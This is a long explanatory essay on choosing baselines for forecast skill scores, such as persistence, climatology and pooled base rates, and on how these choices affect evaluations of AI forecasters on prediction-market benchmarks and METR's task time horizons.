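The lead time at which climatology overtakes persistence varies widely between quantities. For wind speed at 69 weather stations, *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)* (2021) reports that a calibrated form of persistence had errors about 7% smaller than climatology's over the first 24 hours, but that climatology's errors were about 3% smaller over the next 24. Ocean temperatures change far more slowly. In *A Consolidated CLIPER Model for Improved August–September ENSO Prediction Skill*, Lloyd-Hughes, Saunders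 and Rockett (2004) tested forecasts for four regions of the Pacific where El Niño develops, and in three of them persistence was worse than climatology by a lead time of four months.

The mixture is not always the best of the three in practice. On the Greek island of Tilos, Voyant and colleagues forecast the sunlight falling on a tilted surface. At 15 minutes ahead, persistence had an error of 13.5% and the mixture 19.3%, but at 150 minutes the errors were 117% and 26%. In theory the mixture cannot do worse than persistence, but the theory assumes that the mean, variance and correlations stay constant, which is not fully true of real sunlight. Voyant and colleagues recommend trying all the simple methods and using the best one, or else justifying the choice. Choosing on earlier data is safer, because picking the baseline after seeing the results gives it the benefit of hindsight.

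### False skill from pooled base rates

Climatology can be too weak a baseline if it combines unlike cases. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters know each island's climate but can predict nothing more. Daily maximum temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on both islands, and a mean of +α on one and −α on the other. Each forecast is a set of 100 random draws from the local distribution, so it contains no information about the particular day.

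One study simulated 40,000 days on each of two islands and scored the forecast probability that the temperature would exceed zero. When the islands had the same climate, the forecasts correctly showed no skill. As the two climates moved apart, the Brier skill score rose, although the forecasters had learned nothing about the weather. The score rose because the baseline was a single base rate for both islands, which stayed at 50% even as one island became warmer and the other colder.

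A forecaster's skill score on a set of yes-or-no questions depends on which base rate is used as the baseline. Suppose half the questions come from a group in which 10% of the answers are yes, and half from a group in which 90% are. The pooled base rate is 50%, and forecasting 50% for every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who knows only the two group rates forecasts 10% for questions in the first group and 90% for questions in the second. These forecasts miss by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and by 0.9 in the other, so the Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 against the pooled rate and zero against each group's own rate.

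The false skill equals the variance of the groups' base rates divided by the pooled baseline's Brier score. In this example, that is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras argue that evaluators shouldn't pool the groups, though they accept that scores can be calculated this way. One could argue that pooling redefines climatology and that 0.64 is correct under the new definition. But the difference between the groups is itself a useful predictor, and a baseline that leaves it out leads people to wrong conclusions about what the forecaster knows. Pooling also makes real differences between forecasters harder to see, because if the two islands are very different, a good forecaster and a mediocre one both score close to 1.

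The problem can also be large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras checked 25 winters of forecasts across the United States for more than 5 mm of rain in a day, using a different skill measure, the equitable threat score. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted places into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

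Pooling also changes how much each group counts. Richling, Grieger and Rust show in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification* that a pooled skill score is a weighted sum of the groups' skill scores. Each group's weight is its share of the cases multiplied by the ratio of its baseline error to the overall baseline error. In one of their made-up examples, two groups of equal size have baseline errors of 0.26 and 2.70. Halving the forecast error in the first group raises that group's skill from 0.15 to 0.58, but raises the pooled skill only from 0.09 to 0.13. Halving the forecast error in the second group raises the pooled skill to 0.51.

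Persistence has small errors at short lead times and large errors at long ones. If it is the baseline for a score that combines lead times, the score mostly reflects the long ones, even if half the forecasts were for the next day.

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and then, if someone needs a single number, averaging the skill scores. Another option is to ask about events that are equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also suggest scoring the climatological forecasts themselves to confirm that their skill is zero. In small groups, a base rate calculated from the same answers used for scoring fits those answers too well. With 14 answers, its Brier score will be about 7% too low on average.

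### What the baselines mean for AI

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared language models with a pooled base rate. They asked each model for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting it search the web. The questions covered nine domains, including sports, politics and weather. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. The base rate for the whole set scored about 0.216, so the models' skill was roughly 0.11 to 0.15.

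Some or all of that skill could come from knowing which kinds of question usually resolve to "no". If the domains' base rates had a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points, a forecaster who knew only those rates would match the Claude models. Differences between domains could also reflect base rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, but if about 15% of a domain's questions resolve to "yes", anyone can score 0.126 by giving that base rate as the forecast for every question. Comparing each score with what the domain's own base rate would score would be more informative, although entertainment and finance had only 14 questions each.

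Four simple baselines cover most AI evaluations.

| Baseline | What it is in an AI evaluation | How it changes with the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | The latest value, or the assumption that the present situation continues | Usually strong at short lead times and weak at long ones |
| Base rate | How often similar events happen within the same period | The rate itself often depends on the length of the period |
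| No advice | What happens to similar people who receive no advice | Many problems improve or worsen by themselves |
| The same human without AI | What the user would achieve alone with the same time and tools | People also fail more often on longer tasks |

In the simulated software company described earlier, the no-change forecast of cash in four weeks is today's balance. For a question such as "Will the chief executive leave within a year?", the no-change forecast is a probability of zero. Suppose the chance of leaving is 2% a month. The base rate is then 2% over one month and about 22% over twelve. The skill of the base rate measured against "no change" equals the base rate itself, so it rises from 0.02 to 0.22. An AI that forecast only the base rates would therefore seem more skilful over longer periods, as the weather forecaster did when compared with persistence.

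Predicting that an AI system's test score will stay the same can be a strong baseline. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, grouped test questions by date and tried to predict how accurate 19 language models would be on the next period's questions. Repeating a model's latest score gave a smaller average error than using the mean of all its past scores, by about a third with yearly scores and about a fifth with monthly scores. Comparing a new prediction method only with the historical mean would therefore overstate its value.

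The base rate has to match the lead time as well as the kind of event. In the example of the chief executive, a single rate averaged over all periods would be too high for one month and too low for a year. An AI could then get a positive skill score just by accounting for the deadline in the question.

**No advice.** People often ask for help when a problem is at its worst, and some would solve it anyway. Suppose 50% of an AI's users have solved their problem after one month and 70% after six, compared with 40% and 70% of similar people without advice. The advice helped some users solve their problem sooner but did not change how many had solved it by six months. Without this baseline, the rise from 50% to 70% could look like advice working better over time. For a plan, the equivalent baseline is what the user would otherwise have done.

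**The same human without AI.** Suppose people working with an AI succeed on 90% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, and comparable people working alone succeed on 80% and 30%. The AI looks less reliable on long tasks, but it raises the success rate by 30 percentage points there and by only 10 on short ones. However, the share of failures it removes falls slightly, from 50% on short tasks to 43% on long ones. Even with the same baseline, the trend depends on whether the benefit is measured as a difference or a ratio, which is another reason to report the success rates themselves.

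Human and AI forecasters also need to answer the same questions for their scores to be comparable. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 model, 0.135, with crowd scores from two earlier studies. The model did better than one crowd (0.149) and worse than the other (0.121). Since the scores come from different studies, the gaps may reflect differences in question difficulty as much as differences in forecasting skill.

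### No baseline, or one for every horizon

Without a baseline, it is hard to know whether an AI's error comes from the AI or from the task, and whether a much simpler method would do as well. *Means vs. Foundation Models for Emergency Call Forecasting* (2026) tested how well TimeGPT, a large pretrained forecasting model, predicted the number of emergency calls at three lead times. Two formulas that averaged past values did about as well, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. TimeGPT's largest single errors were somewhat smaller than those of the formulas, which might matter to a dispatcher.

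Using one baseline for every horizon causes a different problem, because the baseline is harder to beat at some horizons than at others. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) compares AI forecasts of wildfire smoke over 6, 12 and 24 hours with persistence, which it describes as a deliberately demanding baseline at short horizons. Persistence is probably easier to beat at 24 hours, so a rise in skill relative to it between 6 and 24 hours would not by itself show that the AI forecasts better a day ahead.

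The mix of questions can also change with the horizon. Suppose half the one-week questions come from the 10% group and half from the 90% group, while the six-month questions all have base rates near 50%. An AI that knows only the base rates would have a skill of 0.64 at one week and about zero at six months. This drop would look like a loss of forecasting ability, even though the AI had none at either lead time. Evaluators can avoid this by asking the same questions at several lead times, or at least by comparing each type of question with its own base rate.

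### Is the choice of baseline arbitrary?

Changing the baseline can change the shape of the skill curve over lead times and even reverse a trend, as in the example above, so evaluators have some room to get the result they want. But it can't change which of two forecasters is ahead at a given lead time. If both answer the same questions at that lead time, the one with the smaller error has the higher skill score against any common baseline, although the size of the gap can vary.

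The purpose of the evaluation also narrows the choice of baseline. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, describes the usual baseline as a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. For deciding whether an AI is worth using, the natural baseline is the best the user could do without it. Prediction-market prices, a baseline in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), suit the harder question of whether an AI's forecasts add information that traders don't have. If an evaluation gives no baseline, readers will compare the error with zero.

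Murphy's rule of using the strongest simple method leaves less freedom in choosing a baseline, but what counts as simple is partly a matter of convention. The original El Niño model that Lloyd-Hughes and colleagues tested began as a "no skill" control based on past temperatures, recent trends and climatology. It became one of the more successful El Niño forecasting models. A complicated climate model that fails to beat it may still contain a good deal of useful information about El Niño.

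A shared baseline is still useful because it at least lets readers compare papers' claims. Dazhi Yang complained to AIP Publishing that "all papers claim superiority", though they cannot all be right. Yang's *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019) compared climatology, persistence and a mixture of the two at 32 sites, and recommended the mixture as the standard.

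Listing the raw errors of the AI and of every simple baseline at each lead time would let readers calculate whichever skill score they prefer. Raw scores are also better for rewarding forecasters. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that the usual skill score against climatology is not proper, even when it is built from a proper score, so a forecaster paid by skill score could sometimes expect to gain by reporting a probability they don't believe.

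## AI forecasts of events at short and long lead times

Researchers who test AI forecasts of world events, such as elections and football matches, often compare them with prediction-market prices. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. Because traders react to news, the price becomes more accurate as the event approaches. An AI's forecasts can therefore become more accurate over the same period and still do worse relative to the market.

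### A crossing that the average hides

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* scores 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The evaluation covers 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, of which 76% were sports, 8% entertainment and 7% politics. Many events contain several yes-or-no questions, such as one for each team that could win a championship, for a total of 72,136 questions. At scheduled times before each event resolved, every model received the same news articles and current market prices and gave a probability for each question.

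The models and the market both became more accurate as resolution approached, but the market improved faster. Several leading models had lower Brier scores than the market long before resolution, but the market outperformed them near resolution.

The overall scores don't show this crossing. GPT-5 averaged 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Two forecasters could get such similar averages by performing equally well at every lead time, or by each doing better at different lead times. The average also depends on the share of forecasts made at each lead time. Suppose an AI's Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's a week ahead and 0.04 worse a day ahead. If two-thirds of the forecasts are for a week ahead and the rest are for a day ahead, the AI and the market tie. If the forecasts are split evenly, the market's average is better by 0.01.

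The researchers left out every forecast from the last three hours before resolution. They argue that accuracy by then depends mostly on access to live information rather than reasoning. Some sports markets stay open during the match, so traders can watch the score while the models have only the articles that a shared search program found. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI trading, also stops three hours before resolution, for a similar reason.

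Excluding this period makes sense for comparing how well the models reason. But the market does best in that period, so the overall scores are a poor guide for someone deciding on the day of a match whether to trust the AI or the market price.

### Newer models show the same crossing

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets that resolved after October 2025, only a fifth of them about sports. Each model forecast at five points in a market's life, from 1% to 99% of the way through, without seeing the prices. The table shows the skill of five of the models with web search, relative to the market price at the same moment.

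| Model | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 | −0.07 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 | −0.62 |

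Four of the ten models beat the market at the start, and none did at the end. The results have no margins of error, and all ten models were tested on the same 150 markets, so the small leads at the start could be luck. The decline is much larger than those leads and appears in every model.

Skill relative to the market can fall even when forecasts improve. If the market's Brier score had been 0.20 at the start and 0.05 at the end, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score would have improved from 0.17 to 0.09, even though its skill fell from 0.17 to −0.83.

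The same position in a market's life can also correspond to different lead times. The markets lasted from 2 to 337 days, with a median of 89, so a forecast made 1% of the way through a market could come two days or eleven months before it ended.

Part of the decline may come from how certain the market was. Seven of the ten models beat the market when its price was between 40% and 60%, but all ten did worse than it when the price was below 10% or above 90%. A price near 50% has an average Brier score of about 0.25, which a little extra information can improve on. Prices tend to move towards 0 or 100% as the answer becomes clear, so the late forecasts probably include more of these near-certain markets. Comparing early and late forecasts at similar prices would help separate the effect of certainty from that of lead time.

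Combining a model's forecast with the best available forecast may improve accuracy even when the model is less accurate on its own. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of a calibrated outside forecast on 4,974 questions. But a method that combined the outside forecast with the models' forecasts did about 3% better than the outside forecast alone.

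### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, which set their own deadlines. One of these questions asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute creates the other half by filling in templates from data series such as inflation rates and stock prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives three examples from 28 September 2025, with lead times of 30, 90 and 365 days.

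Forecasters on ForecastBench often answer different questions, so a raw average would favour whoever had the easier set. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. For questions from prediction platforms, it estimates difficulty from the market's own Brier score. For data questions, it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question.

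| Question | Model A's score | Model B's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week ahead | 0.05 | not asked |
| One month ahead | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| One year ahead | not asked | 0.30 |

The raw averages are 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B, a gap of 0.15. On the one question that both answered, B was 0.05 worse. After the adjustment, the estimated gap between the models is 0.05, and the other 0.10 is attributed to differences between the questions.

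This makes the comparison fairer but assumes the gap is the same at every lead time. If B were the better forecaster a year ahead, these scores could not show it. With more shared questions, the adjusted score would average the gaps at different lead times, which could hide a crossing like the one in Prophet Arena.

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. By July 2026, the difference between the superforecasters and the best AI systems was no longer statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI led the AI entries and ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. The institute breaks these standings down by type of question, not by lead time, so they don't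 show whether the AI systems match people at lead times of both a week and a year.

New entries have a record only at short lead times. A system joins the preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its data questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it submits forecasts, so its first ranking covers forecasts of about ten days or less. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. The main leaderboard adds systems after 50 days, before any one-year question can count. The institute's own analysis suggests that the early rankings are stable, but checking this for the longest questions will take years.

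The comparison uses superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in 2024 and links to newer AI systems by statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better by discussing and revising them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

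Some models also copied market prices. In the October 2025 results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and typically differed from them by half a percentage point. Those prices were usually about ten days old by the submission deadline. This delay hardly matters for a question with a year to run, but the price may be badly out of date for a question that resolves within two weeks. A model that copies prices could therefore seem better at long-range forecasting than it is, and worse at short-range forecasting than it would be with current prices.

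### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

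For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave a probability of 60% to the answer that turned out to be right, a lead of 0.26 points means that the bots gave it 59.8%, and a lead of 20 points means that they gave it 49%.

The questions were about events weeks or a few months ahead. Metaculus opened the summer tournament on 18 May and planned to stop adding questions a few weeks before 1 September. If the answers were due by about 1 September, no question had a lead time much over three and a half months. The spring tournament began on 7 January and covered events up to May, so its longest lead times were under five months. Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, which uses 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, reports an average of 38 days between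 forecast and resolution.

The teams may still differ, even though the result isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots' favour. That rules out a gap similar to the previous year's, but not a modest lead for either side. Splitting the questions into three equal groups by lead time would increase the margin of error to about 11 points for each group. The bots could be several points ahead at two weeks and several points behind at three months without the data showing it.

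The bots may also have benefited from forecasting later. In the spring tournament, for which Metaculus published its full method, the professionals had three days to answer each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period. A professional who answered on the first day and didn't return had older information than the bots. Two days of news matter more for a question that resolves in a week than for one that resolves in three months.

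The tournament also tests a single forecast for each question, which forecasters don't need to update. Parity on single forecasts doesn't show how well an AI revises its forecasts as news arrives, which someone who relies on it for months would want to know.

### How the questions change with the lead time

An event is more likely to happen within a longer window, which changes raw scores as well as skill scores. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the chief executive in the earlier example has a 2% chance of leaving each month. If the chance of leaving within the window is p, the best forecast is p, and its expected Brier score is p(1 − p).

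| Window | 1 month | 1 year | 34 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of leaving | 2% | 22% | 50% | 70% | 91% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The forecaster looks excellent at one month, no better than chance at about three years, and good again at ten years, even though it has the same information at each horizon.

In most real question sets, "no" is the more common answer. It was the answer for 73% of the markets in *TimeSeek* and for 67% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sound advice for questions about the next few weeks, but a bot that gave the status quo as much weight in questions about the next ten years would often be wrong.

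Questions that resolve early can distort the scores even more. Suppose an evaluator asks whether each of 1,000 such executives will leave within a year, then scores the questions that have resolved after one month. There are about 20, all resolved "yes", because no question can resolve "no" until the year ends. On these 20, a forecaster who gave every executive the correct 22% chance of leaving has a Brier score of 0.61, and one who gave every executive a 90% chance has 0.01. At the end of the year, their scores on all 1,000 questions are 0.17 and 0.64.

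Evaluators can avoid this by leaving each question out of the evaluation until its original deadline, even if the answer arrives sooner. Questions about the state of the world on a fixed date, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a record on 28 October, don't have this problem.

Counting lead time backwards from the date a question resolves causes a related error. Suppose an executive leaves on 3 March. A forecast made on 2 March about whether they would leave that year is assigned a lead time of one day, although the forecaster had to consider the next ten months. Prophet Arena and *TimeSeek* both count backwards. This method makes no difference for a football match, whose date is known in advance, but it could for an event that may happen at any time before a deadline.

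### Backtests and later knowledge

Researchers must wait a year to score a one-year forecast, so they often run backtests instead, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. But the model may use information from after the supposed forecast date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In feature leakage, the researcher supplies data that contains the later information. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome during training.

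Feature leakage can be hard to spot. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (Guan and Chen, 2026) gives the example of US inflation. The government publishes each month's figure about ten days after the month ends, so a backtest that uses May's figure for a decision on 31 May gives the model a number that had not yet been published.

Telling a model to ignore knowledge from after a cutoff date doesn't reliably work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic statistics from a past date, such as May 2005, and asked for the US interest rate a year later. The prompt told the models to use no knowledge from after a much earlier cutoff, apart from those statistics. The researchers then moved the stated date far into the future, beyond the model's release, keeping the statistics and the cutoff the same. A model that obeyed the instruction should give the same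 range of forecasts both times, but none of the models did.

The two forms of leakage probably distort measured skill at different lead times. Ten days of extra data help a lot in forecasting next month's inflation but only a little in forecasting next year's. A model can recall a memorised outcome as easily for a ten-year forecast as for a one-week forecast, so parametric leakage could make skill look almost constant over lead times at which real forecasts would have none.

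Careful filtering can reduce the problem. Lu collected news for 130 questions on the day they opened, and for another 334 later, using a filter on publication date. The models did not do significantly better on the second set. This is encouraging, but the comparison checks only for leaks through the news articles, because all the events took place after the models' training data ended. With 130 questions in the first set, it could also miss a small leak.

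### Lead time and the age of a model's knowledge

An evaluator can separate the effect of lead time from that of ageing training data by varying one and holding the other fixed. If a model answers new questions every month about events one month away, the lead time stays the same, so any drop in skill comes from its ageing training data. If it answers questions in June about July, September and December, any drop in skill at the later dates comes from the longer lead time. Both conclusions assume that the questions are otherwise alike.

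Dai and colleagues (2025) studied how models age, using questions made from news articles. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, they found that accuracy fell over time, even when the models could retrieve articles. This decline doesn't necessarily show that forecasts are less accurate at longer lead times, because a model that does worse on later news may be out of date.

Retrieval did not solve the problem, and the reason is less clear. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that a model's training data contains a lot of background on the period it covers, such as policy details and officials' statements. The model lacks this background for later periods, and a few search results may not replace it.

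As a market in *TimeSeek* approaches its close, the lead time shrinks but the model's training data get older, so a model without search falls further behind the traders every day. Search changed the models' skill by between −0.08 and 0.21 at the start of a market's life, but raised it by between 0.73 and 1.71 at the end. Without search, the models' losses near the close would have been far larger.

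A fair market baseline for models that cannot search is the price on the day their training data end. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses this price for 15 models and 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold, because the closing price includes news that the models could not have seen. If nobody had traded by then, the study uses the market's opening probability, which is 50% by default. Since no traders set that default, it can make the models look better than they would against real traders.

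### The same questions at seven lead times

A simulated world avoids most of these problems, because a researcher can ask the same question at every lead time and see all the answers at once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast its state at seven later points, from 30 to 210 turns ahead.

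For yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 at a lead time of 30 turns, peaked at 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at 210 turns, the longest lead time. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the models did worse than this baseline at 150 and 210 turns. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 however uncertain the game is. The models must therefore have been overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated at those two lead times.

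Forecasts of quantities show the same pattern. The models estimated a level that each civilization's treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. In a related analysis that Lee, Merrill and Karger describe, about half the outcomes fell below that level at 180 to 210 turns. The models could interpret the reports, since they answered questions about turn 60 almost perfectly.

The average CRPS for quantities also rose, from 0.134 to 0.639, but this is harder to interpret because treasuries and cities can grow a lot in 210 turns, which would raise even a good forecaster's error. A baseline at each lead time, such as the spread of outcomes in other games, would show how much of the increase comes from the models. The game also has simple computer-controlled players, and a model that forecasts them badly may still forecast elections well.

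### Forecasts of years

No AI system has a record of live forecasts over ten or twenty years, because language models that can make them are too new, so the closest evidence comes from forecasts made by people.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored estimates that experts made in 1988 and 1997 of the chance that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Such changes are rare, so long-range forecasters are more likely to do well on them than on most political questions. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with lead time on topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range.

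This suggests that political forecasting, like weather forecasting, has no single limit on how far ahead it can be useful. Knowledge about things that change slowly can remain useful for decades. But the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts implies, because one event can settle many questions. For example, the break-up of the Soviet Union redrew the borders of a large part of Europe and Asia.

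Most other records of long-range forecasting are hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed attempts to check forecasts of ten years or more. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, very few came with probabilities, and most of the studies did not compare the forecasts with a simple baseline. The poor quality of this evidence is a reason to be uncertain about long-range forecasting, but it does not prove that such forecasting is impossible.

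EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, with lead times from hours to years. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic errors in some important areas. But questions with short lead times resolve sooner and may make up most of such a sample. Crowds that knew only the base rates could also be just as well calibrated.

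If AI follows the human pattern, its long-range skill will depend heavily on the topic, and its parity with professionals over a few months will be weak evidence of how well it forecasts a decade ahead. AI might do best on questions with many historical precedents, because it can recall and compare far more of them than a person can.

There are also reasons to doubt the comparison. Nobody can repeat Tetlock's test on a current language model without leakage, because the model's training data covers the 25 years that followed 1988, which the experts had to forecast. Many models are trained on similar text, so they might share blind spots that a varied group of experts would not. If AI speeds up technological or political change, variables that moved slowly in the past may move faster, which would make both human and AI forecasts less accurate.

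By the time anyone can score a ten-year forecast, the model that made it will be many generations out of date. The score would still show whether such questions are predictable and which methods worked, but it would be weak evidence about the model then in use.

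## How AI success rates fall as tasks get longer

AI agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of this decline, METR's time horizon, using 170 software and research tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which METR estimates the agent will succeed half the time.

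### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human professional. It generally gives professionals the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

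An agent then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when human time is on a logarithmic scale:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the decline. METR chooses the values of h and b that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

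The horizontal axis measures how long tasks take people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours. The people come to each task without background knowledge, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An experienced employee who already knew the project might need much less than 12 hours.

The logistic curve is a convenient choice and does not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it, on a collection of mathematical programming problems, with the exponential decay that would follow from a constant chance of failure per unit of work. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

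### How the required success rate changes the horizon

Half the time is not often enough for many uses. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon depends heavily on the steepness, b. Suppose agent A has h = 4 hours and b = 1, and agent B has h = 3 hours and b = 2. A has the longer horizon at 50%, but at 80% A's horizon is 4 × 1/4 = 1 hour and B's is 3 × √(1/4) = 1.5 hours.

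| Task length in human time | 30 min | 1 h | 1.5 h | 3 h | 4 h | 8 h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate of A | 89% | 80% | 73% | 57% | 50% | 33% |
| Success rate of B | 97% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% | 12% |

The curves cross at 2 hours 15 minutes, where both agents succeed 64% of the time. B is the better choice for shorter tasks and A for longer ones.

The success rate to require depends on how long checking takes and how bad a failure would be. Suppose someone lets an agent try each task first, checks the result, and does the task themselves if the agent failed. If checking takes a fraction k of the time needed to do the task, letting the agent try first saves time on average whenever its success rate is above k. The 50% horizon is the break-even length when checking takes half as long as doing the task. If checking takes only a tenth as long, A saves time on tasks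 of up to 36 hours and B on tasks of up to 9 hours. This calculation assumes that the checks catch every failure. Where a missed failure would do serious harm, the required success rate could be far above 80%.

In some of METR's own results, the ranking of models changes with the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes results in which Grok 4 led OpenAI's o3 at a 50% success rate, with a time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the lead at 20 minutes each. But Grok 4's lead over o3 at 50% is only about 20%, and METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

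It isn't clear that agents differ in steepness. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR fitted several kinds of curve and tested how well each predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar test with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared steepness did better on 11 of them. If b is the same for every agent, the agent with the longest horizon at 50% also has the longest at 80% and at 99%, and rankings like those of A and B never reverse.

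Either way, each agent's 50% horizon is much longer than its 80% horizon. In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%.

### Where the estimates stand

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the longest 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has doubled every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. By May 2026, the best models had reached the upper end of the task suite, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

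METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite. According to The Information's report on the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the original doubling time of seven months.

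This is faster than Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

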